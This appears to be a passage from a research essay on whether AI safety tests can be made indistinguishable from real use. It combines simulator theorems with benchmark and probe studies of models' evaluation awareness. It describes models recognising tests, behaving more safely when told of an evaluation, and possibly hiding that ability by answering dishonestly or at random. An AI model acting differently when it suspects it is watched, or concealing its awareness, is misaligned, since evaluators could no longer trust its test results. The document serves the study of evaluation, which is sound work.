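The weaker party does win in one artificial setting. In work on attacks on classifiers, Głuch and colleagues construct a learning task in which an attacker with strictly fewer resources than the defender can produce queries that look like ordinary data and still cause errors in every model the defender can efficiently train. Evaluators want tests like these queries, since a good safety test looks like real use and brings out failures.

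The construction relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and on a task designed around it. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with such an attack must contain a cryptographic primitive. They show that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, when the task has bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can label data. So whether a weak party can fool a strong one depends on the task, and nobody has shown that everyday conversation is a task where it can.

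### Fooling a bounded class

The theory is much more favourable to the generator if the distinguisher class is bounded and the generator may be larger. Suppose a model under test sends a query x to a database. The real database returns an error with probability g(x), and a simulated database returns one with probability h(x). The distinguisher sees the query and whether there was an error, and has to guess which database answered.

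Trevisan and colleagues prove that for every g, every size s and every ε, there is a simulator h that no circuit of size s can distinguish from g with an advantage above ε. The size of h is at most s times a fixed power of 1/ε. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) restates the theorem with a size of O(s/ε²).

One of the proofs builds the simulator step by step:

1. Start with any guess for h, such as zero for every query.
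2. Look for a distinguisher in the class with an advantage above ε.
3. If there is one, adjust h slightly in the direction that reduces this advantage, keeping all probabilities between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such distinguisher is left.

Each adjustment reduces the mean squared difference between h and g by at least a fixed amount. The difference can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) uses a version that stops after fewer than 2/ε² adjustments. Each adjustment adds a distinguisher's circuit to the simulator, so the simulator's size is proportional to s/ε².

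This means fewer than 200 adjustments for an advantage of 0.1, and fewer than 20,000 for 0.01. For an advantage of one in ten million, which a lethal action might require, the limit is 200 trillion.

The finished simulator may still be wrong about many individual queries, but no distinguisher in the class can separate the queries where h is too high from those where it is too low.

Test designers do something similar by hand when they find out what gives a test away, fix it and look again. But the proof assumes that someone can find a successful distinguisher whenever one exists and can check its performance against the real database. It shows that a small simulator exists, but not how hard it would be to find. If designers check only the distinguishers they can think of, the guarantee covers only those.

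The theorem also applies to whole inputs as well as single answers, but simulating them can take much more computation. Suppose real inputs are n bits long and no input has a probability above 2^−(n−k), so k measures how far the inputs fall short of complete randomness. Trevisan and colleagues show that a simulator can match this level of randomness and fool all circuits of size s using s × poly(1/ε, 2ᵏ) computation, where "poly" is some polynomial.

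This works well for nearly random data, but text is far from random. A 1,000-character message takes 8,000 bits to store. If the most likely such message has probability 2^−2000, then k is 6,000, and 2^6000 has more than 1,800 digits.

Most of this complexity comes from requiring the simulator to be as varied as the real distribution. Trevisan and colleagues, crediting Elad Verbin, point out that without this requirement a random sample of s × poly(1/ε) real inputs is enough. The generator only has to pick an input from that sample.

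### Fooling a discriminator with a short list

The same thing happens in generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network learns to produce data such as images while a discriminator network learns to tell the generator's output from real data. Training continues until the discriminator does no better than guessing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that even then, the generator's output need not be close to the real distribution.

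Let p be the number of parameters in the discriminator, and let L limit how fast its output can change as its parameters change. With the simplest scoring rule, the result is that a random list of m real examples fools every such discriminator to within ε if

m ≥ c × p × log(Lp/ε) / ε²

for some constant c. This fails with probability at most e^−p over the choice of the list. A generator that only repeats memorised examples can therefore win, even if the real distribution has vastly more variety. Giving the discriminator more real examples to train on does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

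The generator can also be a network instead of a list. Arora and colleagues show that if a small generator network can produce any single chosen example, one network can combine enough of these small networks to fool all discriminators with p parameters. The combined network's size is on the order of p² × log(p/ε)/ε², ignoring some constants, so doubling the discriminator's size makes the generator in this construction about four times as large.

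A distinguisher with no size limit can always recognise the list, just as it can recognise the output of a pseudorandom generator. Arora and colleagues prove that for a continuous distribution, a standard measure of the list's distance from the true distribution stays at its maximum however long the list is. A small advantage may therefore mean either that the two distributions are close or only that the class of distinguishers is too weak to detect the difference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes about these theorems.

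The constant c is unspecified, but a simple count gives an estimate of the list length. Suppose each of the p parameters takes 8 bits, so one network design has at most 2^(8p) versions. For any one version, the probability that a random list misrepresents the real distribution by more than ε falls exponentially as the list gets longer. Adding up these probabilities over all versions gives a list length of about 2.8p/ε². To fool every network with a billion parameters to within 1%, the list would need about 28 trillion real inputs.

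### How growth in capability weakens the guarantee

For a fixed advantage, the simulator in the theorem of Trevisan and colleagues grows in proportion to the size of the distinguishers, so fooling models ten times as large requires a simulator about ten times as large. Reducing the advantage by a factor of ten requires a simulator about a hundred times as large.

If the test set stays the same, the guarantee gets weaker as models grow. Rearranging the count above shows that a list of m real inputs guarantees an advantage of at most about √(2.8p/m). The next table uses 1.3 million inputs, roughly the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues had.

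| Parameters in the distinguisher | Guaranteed limit on the advantage |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | No guarantee |

This guarantee is no use for current language models, which have billions of parameters. But it covers every network of a given size, including one trained to recognise exactly this list. A much stronger guarantee holds for a single model that has had no contact with the list. With 95% confidence, the share of the 1.3 million inputs that the model labels "test" is within 0.12 percentage points of the share it would label "test" across the whole stream of real use, whatever the model's size.

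A model that has learned a fixed test set needs very little capacity to recognise it. A program could store a 64-bit fingerprint of each of 10,000 test inputs in 80 kilobytes, and it would almost never mistake a new real input for one of them. So a model can tell the test inputs from real ones if it has seen them and is large enough to remember them.

Dwork and Tankala showed that a simulator can fool much larger distinguishers if its size may depend on the target. For any target and any k, there is some size s at which a simulator fools distinguishers of size sᵏ. They call it a supersimulator. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Trevisan and colleagues, which applies when the simulator's size is fixed first and the target is then chosen to defeat it.

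The reason is that h can improve only a limited number of times. If a distinguisher of size s¹⁰⁰ beats the current simulator, we add the distinguisher's circuit to the next version, which is larger and must therefore be tested against still larger distinguishers. With an advantage of 0.1, this can happen fewer than 200 times, after which no distinguisher of the required size succeeds.

This would be ideal for testing a model stronger than its evaluators, but the bounds are far too large. For k = 100 and an advantage of 0.1, Dwork and Tankala guarantee a suitable size somewhere between n and n^(10³⁰⁰), where n is the length of the input in bits. No one could build anything near the upper end, and evaluators would not know in advance which size works. An advantage of 0.1 would also be too large for most safety purposes.

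### What the model knows about its tests

A distinguisher's strength depends on how much it knows about the generator as well as on its size. In 2021, Dwork and others introduced outcome indistinguishability, a framework for judging whether predicted outcomes can be distinguished from real ones. It has four levels of access, which Dwork and Tankala summarise. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent of each level in AI testing.

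| Level | What the distinguisher gets besides the input and the outcome | Rough equivalent for a model under test |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | The model sees one test and knows nothing about how evaluators made it |
| Sample access | The simulator's prediction for that input | The test reveals some of the generator's settings for that case |
| Oracle access | Answers to a limited number of queries to the simulator | The model sends commands to a simulated computer and reads the results |
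| Code access | A full description of the simulator | The model's training data included the generator's source code |

The simulator gets larger as the distinguisher gets more access to it. Without access, its size grows as 1/ε², where ε is the distinguisher's advantage. With sample access, Dwork and Tankala report that all known constructions have an exponent above 2, and one version has an exponent of 4. At an advantage of 0.01, an exponent of 4 raises the factor from 10,000 to 100 million. With code access, the distinguisher has to be larger than the simulator to read its description, which is why supersimulators are enormous.

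Unlike a fixed written question, any test with simulated tools gives the model something like oracle access, because the model chooses its own commands. A simulated file system may look realistic when the model opens the three files the designer expected, but fail when it opens a fourth.

A cryptographic generator stays secure if everyone knows the program, but not if they know the seed, because anyone can then recompute the output and compare. Evaluators can likewise publish a general description of how they make tests and draw new ones in secret. Publishing the tests is like revealing the seed, because a later model may see them in training and recognise them however realistic they are.

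Keeping a test generator's random choices secret doesn't make its tests hard to recognize if there are too few possible choices. A program that combines 50 invented companies with 20 kinds of fraud can produce only 1,000 tests. Publishing such a program is riskier than publishing a cryptographic generator, because a model could learn the pattern all 1,000 tests share without solving a computationally hard problem.

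### Exact replay of real inputs

Evaluators don't need a hardness assumption if they use real inputs. Suppose they take a random message that a user has just sent to a deployed model and give it to a new model with the same instructions and files. If the new model would have received the same traffic in deployment, the test distribution is identical to the real one. Then no distinguisher, however large, has any advantage, so the failure rate for first responses in tests predicts the rate in deployment without a correction for detectability.

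This requires fresh messages, because a model may have seen old ones in training, and because old messages are a sample of past use, which may differ from current use. The evaluators also can't edit the messages. Even replacing real names with invented ones to protect privacy gives the model something to detect.

Evaluators can replay some kinds of messages more often than others. Suppose they replay only questions about fraud, drawn at random from all the real ones. A model might work out that most fraud questions it sees are tests, but it can't tell which ones, so it has to treat them all alike. Its failure rate on fraud questions in tests therefore predicts its failure rate on them in deployment, and the evaluators can adjust for how common these questions are.

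Replay stops being exact when the model's answer calls for a response. Suppose a user asked an earlier model for help with a letter to a landlord, and supplied the address when the model asked for it. If the new model writes the letter immediately, the user's recorded reply no longer makes sense. The evaluators can stop after the first answer, which leaves later behaviour untested. They can keep the earlier model's answer in the conversation and test what comes next, but then the new model sees an answer attributed to it that it might never have written. Or they can simulate the user's reply, which brings back the problem of building a good simulator.

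Computer tasks have the same problem, often from the first command. Reading a frozen copy of a company's files can give exactly the same result as reading the originals. But if the model emails a supplier, somebody has to invent the reply, and if it makes a payment, somebody has to stop the money from moving. The need to prevent harm creates another difference between the test and deployment, called the safe-to-dangerous shift.

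Errors in simulated responses add up over a long task. If no distinguisher in the class gains an advantage of more than 0.1% from any single simulated response, whatever came before it, then 50 responses can give an advantage of up to 5%. This bound comes from replacing the real responses with simulated ones one at a time and adding up the changes. Keeping the total at 0.1% would mean limiting the advantage from each response to 0.002%. If the simulator's size grows as 1/ε², where ε is the advantage allowed per response, the simulator would have to be 2,500 times as large.

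### Signals a generator cannot forge

Some real inputs contain information that an evaluator can't create. The clearest example is a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce. Some websites publish signed records of the current date. In an online post about the limits of testing, Vojta Kovařík and a co-author describe these records as essentially impossible to fake.

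Goldwasser notes that secure digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. Cryptographic generators need the same assumption. If one-way functions exist, a weak generator can produce bits that look random to a much stronger observer, but the real world can produce signatures that a much stronger generator can't forge. An evaluator therefore can't count on cryptographic hardness to make tests undetectable, because the same hardness can keep the evaluator from forging signatures found in deployment.

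If 5% of real inputs contain a valid signature of a kind that never appears in tests, even a small program that checks for it can distinguish real inputs from tests with an advantage of 0.05, and a larger generator would not reduce this.

This is consistent with the theorem that some simulator can fool any bounded class, because the simulator in the theorem may contain genuine signatures copied from real inputs. Evaluators can also copy signatures from recorded data, as long as the signed dates fit the rest of the test, but they can't sign a date or a document of their own choosing. They could feed live data from the real source into the test, but then everything else in the test has to agree with it. Alternatively, the developer could remove such signals in deployment too, so that their absence doesn't indicate a test, although some tasks need the information.

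Kovařík and a co-author conjecture that high-stakes situations are the hardest to simulate, because important tasks tend to involve large amounts of real information. The simulator theorem gives a separate reason to expect these situations to be hard to simulate. The worse the possible harm, the smaller the advantage evaluators can accept, and the size of the simulator grows with the inverse square of that advantage.

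## Experiments that ask models to tell tests from real use

The most direct way to measure a model's advantage is to show it transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which is which. Current models do much better than guessing. In EvalDetectBench, which covers models released up to March 2026, the best model has an advantage of at least 0.53. For tests like these, the transfer bound therefore can't rule out a failure rate in deployment 53 percentage points above the rate in tests. The exact size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on who wrote the transcripts, how the researchers worded their questions, and how closely the tests matched real use in topic.

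### The first measurements

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and co-authors, 2024) included an early version of the game, which Li and colleagues describe as a classification task on short text excerpts. *AwarenessBench*, by a separate team (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), adapted the task and gave it to 18 models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. One item shows the model a text and asks whether its answer would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities. The team also tested 36 engineers, PhD students and high-school students on 13 abilities, and this was the only one on which the median model beat the people. The task doesn't measure a model's distinguishing advantage, though, because the benchmark reports only accuracy and a short excerpt leaves out most of what a model would see during a real task.

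Needham and co-authors made the first large measurement in 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally among test chats, real chats, agentic tests and real agentic work. In agentic transcripts, the model uses tools to carry out a longer task. Nine models judged each transcript by answering five differently worded questions, and two people did the same for comparison.

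The study scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, with 0.83 overall. On chats alone, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, while human judges scored 0.81. On agentic transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and human judges 0.996.

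Agentic transcripts are longer, so they give a judge more evidence. The models mentioned clues such as unusual formatting, synthetic web pages and the hidden "flags" that a security exercise asks a model to find. Some of the strongest models named the benchmark a transcript came from, which suggests that they had learned about it in training. The human participants scored almost perfectly on agentic transcripts, which is mildly encouraging for evaluators because a person who can see what gives a test away has a chance of fixing it.

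### Converting AUROC into advantage

A judge can give each transcript a score and label it a test if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tests but mislabels more real transcripts. The ROC curve plots the share of tests caught against the share of real transcripts mislabelled at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, so it summarises performance across all thresholds, but a distinguisher uses only one. Its advantage is the share of tests caught at that threshold minus the share of real transcripts mislabelled.

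Let J be the largest advantage at any threshold. The curve can never be more than J above the diagonal, and it can never be above 1. These two limits cut a right triangle out of the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − J, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2

Rearranging this gives a lower limit on the best advantage:

J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

For an upper limit, assume that the curve is concave, which means that it only gets flatter from left to right. It then lies on or above the two straight lines that join its best point to the corners of the diagonal. The area under those lines is (1 + J)/2, so

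J ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

If the ROC curve is concave, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a best advantage between 0.42 and 0.66, and its AUROC of 0.95 on agentic transcripts corresponds to one between 0.68 and 0.90. Without concavity, the upper limit is the AUROC itself.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents obey requests to shut down, reports results at a threshold as well as an AUROC, so we can use it to check the conversion. The researchers averaged the scores of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On a set of labelled transcripts, the average had an AUROC of 0.942, so the best advantage should lie between 0.66 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.95, the judges caught 90.0% of the tests and mislabelled 8.2% of the real transcripts, an advantage of about 0.82. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose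 the threshold on the same transcripts.

In the same results, the judges' advantage depends heavily on the threshold. Each score was the judges' estimate of the probability that a transcript was a test, and real transcripts scored 0.807 on average. A judge that said "test" whenever this estimate passed 50% would mislabel at least 61% of the real transcripts, so its advantage would be below 0.4. The Decoder reports that the models Needham and co-authors tested all said "test" too often as well. AUROC does not measure this bias. To use the full advantage in practice, a model would have to know that real conversations usually look somewhat like tests to it, and raise its threshold to compensate.

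### Newer models score higher

EvalDetectBench updates the 2025 study with newer tests and a wider range of real conversations. It has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The real transcripts come from public sources such as shared chats and published coding sessions. For most of the agentic tests, Li and colleagues recorded a new attempt by each judge model, so that it judged its own behaviour rather than another model's.

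They also chose the questions separately for each judge. They tried every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. Most of the questions are directly about testing. A few are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions for which the judge's answer suggests a test.

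| Judge | Released | AUROC | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
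| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.74 |
| Four open models | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.34 to 0.62 |

Scores rise from older to newer releases in all three closed-source families. I put the most weight on Google's rise, since it is large and compares two models of the same tier. Anthropic's is larger, but it compares Haiku, the company's small model, with Opus, its large one, so model size may explain part of the rise. OpenAI's rise is small, and by a standard formula the margin of error on a score near 0.80 with this many transcripts is about ±0.03.

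Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in the 2025 study and 0.76 in this one, which used different transcripts and questions. That gap is larger than OpenAI's improvement over eleven months.

Nobody seems to have published an AUROC for a model released after March 2026. Biyani and colleagues ran their shutdown tests on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but had only the two older models judge transcripts. The trend suggests that the newest models would score higher than those in the table, but two or three data points per model family are too few to estimate by how much.

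### Who wrote the real transcripts

How test-like a real transcript looks depends partly on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions from the same six models. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, even though all the sessions were equally real. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, with an average score 0.155 below the rest.

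To test whether the cause was the models' style or the kind of work their users brought them, the researchers cut each conversation down to the first request and the first reply. When the judges replaced the original reply with one of their own, the writer's share of the variance fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. The order also reversed, with requests to Opus 4.5 now looking the most test-like. Most of the effect therefore comes from how the models write.

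This can raise or lower an AUROC. If the real transcripts come from a model with a natural style and the tests from a model with a stiff one, a judge that detects only style will appear to detect tests. In EvalDetectBench the effect seems to lower scores, because replies by GPT and Gemini models make real sessions look more like tests. Six judges scored higher when the real transcripts came only from their own model family.

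Rewriting the end of each conversation does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues deleted up to nine of the last messages and had the judge rewrite them, but the writer's share of the variance stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%, presumably because the earlier messages still had the first model's style. Tests that replay old conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues do, have the same weakness.

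Li and colleagues instead correct the scores. They group the real transcripts by model family and by type (chat or agentic), rescale each group's scores to match those of the judge's own family, and mix the result into the original scores with a weight of 10%. This raises the AUROC by another 0.03 to 0.07.

That is a large gain for such a small adjustment, and ties may explain part of it. A judge that answers five questions can give only six scores, so many real transcripts tie with tests, and each tie counts as half a success. If the correction lowers a real transcript from 1 to 0.99, every tie with a test that scored 1 becomes a full success. The correction also changes only the scores of real transcripts, so a model would have to know already which ones are real to apply it. The uncorrected scores in the table are better for estimating an advantage.

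### The wording of the questions

A badly chosen question makes a model look less able than it is. Choosing questions for each judge raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over the fixed set from the 2025 study, although it made no improvement for three of the six judges. The search also inflates the scores slightly. Li and colleagues tried more than 21,000 combinations on a fifth of the transcripts, so some of the winners will have won partly by luck, and the reported AUROC covers the full set, which includes that fifth.

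A model can give opposite answers about the same transcripts depending on how it is asked whether they are tests. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and GDPval, a set of office tasks. When asked whether the motivation was to get practical work done or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time, but it chose "benchmark" more than 89% of the time when asked whether the transcript came from a benchmark or from production. Both answers are reasonable because these benchmarks consist of realistic work. It isn't obvious which belief would govern the model's behaviour, and averaging over the questions hides the difference.

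Models can also interpret the same clue differently. One GDPval task is to make a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the prompt includes a note that somebody will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, reasoning that real work also has review criteria.

### Differences in topic and format

A judge can also separate tests from real use without noticing anything artificial, if the two differ in subject or format. In EvalDetectBench, 76% of the tests are chats and the rest are agentic, while only 56% of the real transcripts are chats. A one-line program that labels every chat a test would have an advantage of 0.20. The 2025 study avoided this problem by using equal numbers of each type.

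Topic and format are legitimate clues if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can recognise a particular collection of tests, because the model can use them. But they bias the estimate upward when it is meant to show whether the model would recognise a test that matched real use in topic and format.

The UK AISI case study shows how much harder tests can be to detect when they closely match real use. The researchers took their own sessions with Claude Code, a coding assistant, had a model summarise each task, and reran the tasks in an environment where another model simulated the user and the tools. They showed the judges one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. The best judge was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. If we treat 62% as an AUROC of 0.62, the best advantage is between 0.13 and 0.24, far below the figures in the table. But when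 the tasks gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every judge still rated the simulated sessions as more test-like than real ones, which is another example of task-driven awareness.

Mistakes in the labels have the opposite effect. The 333 "real" transcripts in EvalDetectBench include 20 from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke a model into bad answers. Calling these transcripts tests is defensible, but the study marks a judge wrong for it. If a judge rated them like ordinary tests, they would lower its AUROC from about 0.91 to 0.89. The public sources also differ from any one company's traffic, and the direction of that error is unknown.

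### What asking does to the answer

Asking a model whether it is being tested prompts it to consider that possibility. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason. AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it stays the same if the question raises every score by the same amount. But it can change if the question affects some scores more than others. For example, the question might raise the scores of ambiguous real conversations but barely change those of obvious tests, which were already high. The two groups' scores would then be closer together, and the AUROC would fall.

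Even a perfectly measured AUROC is weak evidence of how often a model would consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on this, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but the bound isn't strict, because a model might respond to some feature of tests, for example by refusing more often, without being able to report it when asked.

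Recognizing a test also looks easier in hindsight than it is during a task. A judge usually reads the whole transcript, but a model has to act before it has seen the end. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of real developers' coding sessions. The judges scored these recordings 0.43 on average without the request, and 0.79 with the request and the model's response included. A model in the middle of such a session might have little reason to suspect a test until the request arrived, but that is also when it decides what to do.

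The hardest problem is that models may not answer honestly. A model that wanted evaluators to trust its test results would have a reason to hide how well it recognises tests, which would push the estimate down. If it reversed all its answers, an AUROC of 0.89 would become 0.11, and evaluators would notice a score so far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It would have to mix in enough random answers to score near 0.5. Li and colleagues point out that neither their study nor earlier ones tested whether the models answered honestly.

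### One judge and a whole class

A prompted model is only one distinguisher, so its measured advantage is a lower limit for any class that contains it, whereas the transfer bound needs an upper limit. (This doesn't conflict with treating the score as a rough upper bound on spontaneous recognition, which concerns how often one model would notice a test unasked.)

The class would normally contain stronger distinguishers too. The same model might do better with other questions, or with several transcripts from the same source to compare. Li and colleagues did not train their judges for the task, because they did not want to overestimate what the models can do as released, but the class would also include a trained copy of the model and a linear probe on its activations.

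A high score is therefore much more informative than a low one. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 shows that the tests and real transcripts in EvalDetectBench are distinguishable, even if part of the score comes from topic and format.

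## Experiments on model internals, model size and behaviour

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, instead of relying on its answers about testing. In most of the open models they have examined, they can use these numbers to distinguish tests from real use better than chance. Researchers disagree about whether the separation between the two grows with model size. A model that can distinguish tests from real use often behaves much the same in both.

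### Training a linear probe

A probe starts from pairs of texts, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting real use. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers run the model on both and record the activation at one layer. Subtracting the average activation for the deployment texts from the average for the test texts gives a direction v. The probe's score for a new text with activation a is

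score = a · v

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Some researchers fit v by logistic regression instead. Either way, the scores give an AUROC, just as a judge's scores do.

A high AUROC shows that the information is present at that layer in a form a weighted sum can extract, but not that later layers use it. A model's activations probably also show whether a request for help with fraud contains a semicolon, but this information need not affect whether the model helps.

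Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They built six versions of the probe at each of the model's 80 layers, then kept the best layer for each version. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the six selected probes had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.83.

The researchers built one of these probes by asking the model very simple questions, such as whether it was being evaluated, and comparing its activations on the answers "yes" and "no". This probe scored 0.816, which corresponds to a best advantage between 0.39 and 0.63. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The probe therefore detects more than length or punctuation, but these controls don't rule out that it detects topic or layout. Choosing the probe's layer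 on the same prompts used to score it also inflates the score a little.

In four sets of deception tests, the same probe labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. It also tended to mislabel real users' maths questions when they resembled benchmark problems.

Heidari and colleagues tested their probes on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and repeated the test with ten random draws. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. A random direction did not produce the same separation. At several layers of the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the probe ranked the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order more often than not.

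Olmo's developers publish intermediate versions of their models, which let the researchers see when the distinction appears. It was already present after pretraining on ordinary text, became clearer with fine-tuning on example answers, and hardly changed after that. Models therefore seem to learn much of the distinction before any safety training.

### Prompt format

A probe, like a judge, could score well from layout alone, for example by noticing the four lettered options of a benchmark question.

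*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, ordinary chat requests of similar length, chat requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and free-form lines from a dialogue benchmark.

A standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, labelled 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests, and none of the free-form test items. Rewriting chats in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. A broader probe, trained on all four groups, made far fewer mistakes. Devbunova's percentages convert directly into advantages:

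| Comparison | Standard probe | Broader probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Benchmark questions and rewritten chats | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Free-form test items and ordinary chats | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Evaluators could defeat the standard probe by matching the layout of real requests, but that would not defeat the broader probe.

Even the broader probe may have learned to recognise the sources of prompts rather than their purpose, because one model had rewritten all the reformatted chats and all the free-form test items came from one dataset. It labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests.

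Format also affects results when researchers ask the model directly. When Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508 on these prompts, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts.

Probes can also fail to transfer between benchmarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict when a purpose-built model would print a special marker. One direction built from contrasting examples scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485. The best of the trained probes had a median of 0.661.

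### Model size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) claims that the internal signal grows with model size according to a power law. The study covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and uses the yes-or-no examples from Nguyen and colleagues. A model's awareness score is the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts the same as 0.8. A power law for this score has the form

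distance = c × Nᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and c and b are constants. The exponent b determines what the law predicts for larger models, but the paper's text gives neither a value for b nor a margin of error.

Extrapolation depends heavily on the missing exponent, b. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so the law must fail above some model size. Suppose the curve passes through 0.316 at 70 billion parameters, the distance that Nguyen and colleagues' simple probe gives for Llama-3.3-70B. The law would then predict perfect separation, a distance of 0.5, at about 690 billion parameters if b were 0.2 and at about 6.9 trillion if b were 0.1.

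The choice of models also weakens the claim. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis. They suspected these models had seen the benchmarks in training, but the Qwen results also didn't follow the trend. The paper names only ten models from other families, and just one of those families has more than two sizes. The measurement also depends on format. For GPT-OSS-20B, the default chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, gave a much higher score than two alternatives.

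*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with the same examples and test prompts on 11 models and didn't find the law. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, it went up and down as size increased. The highest score, 0.873, came from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study. Nayan and colleagues also got their highest probe score, 0.860, from this model's instruction-tuned version.

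With 400 test prompts, the margin of error on each AUROC is about ±0.05, too small to explain the fall in Gemma 2. Manek also looked for signs that Qwen had memorised the test prompts and found none. These results show that the law isn't general, and I would not use it to forecast the awareness of a larger model. The original study's measurements may still be right, because Manek tested different model generations.

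Larger models may still be better at answering questions about testing. Across 37 models, Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.07 in AUROC on chat transcripts. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The rise across commercial releases doesn't show how much is due to size and how much to training, because newer models differ in both.

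### From separability to behaviour

By the transfer bound, the gap between a model's behaviour in evaluation and in deployment can't exceed the best advantage its later layers could get in telling the two apart from its activations. A linear probe gives only a lower limit on that advantage, because the later layers can also do nonlinear calculations. If the probe's AUROC is 0.7, the best advantage is at least about 0.23, but the behaviour gap may be much smaller.

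To measure the gap, researchers have to change the apparent setting and record what the model does. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave models 313 forbidden requests, each set in a role-play designed to get past refusals. They compared a prompt that contained no information about testing with one that described a formal safety evaluation in detail.

Their models include Qwen 2.5 at five of the sizes that Manek probed:

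| Qwen 2.5 size | Best probe AUROC (Manek) | Change in safe answers when told of the evaluation (Fan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.711 | −2 points |
| 3 billion | 0.792 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 0.690 | +6 points |
| 14 billion | 0.754 | +14 points |
| 32 billion | 0.730 | +19 points |

The 3-billion-parameter model has the highest probe score but shows no change in behaviour. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. But in this family, larger models respond more strongly to being told about a test, even though the probe score doesn't rise steadily with size.

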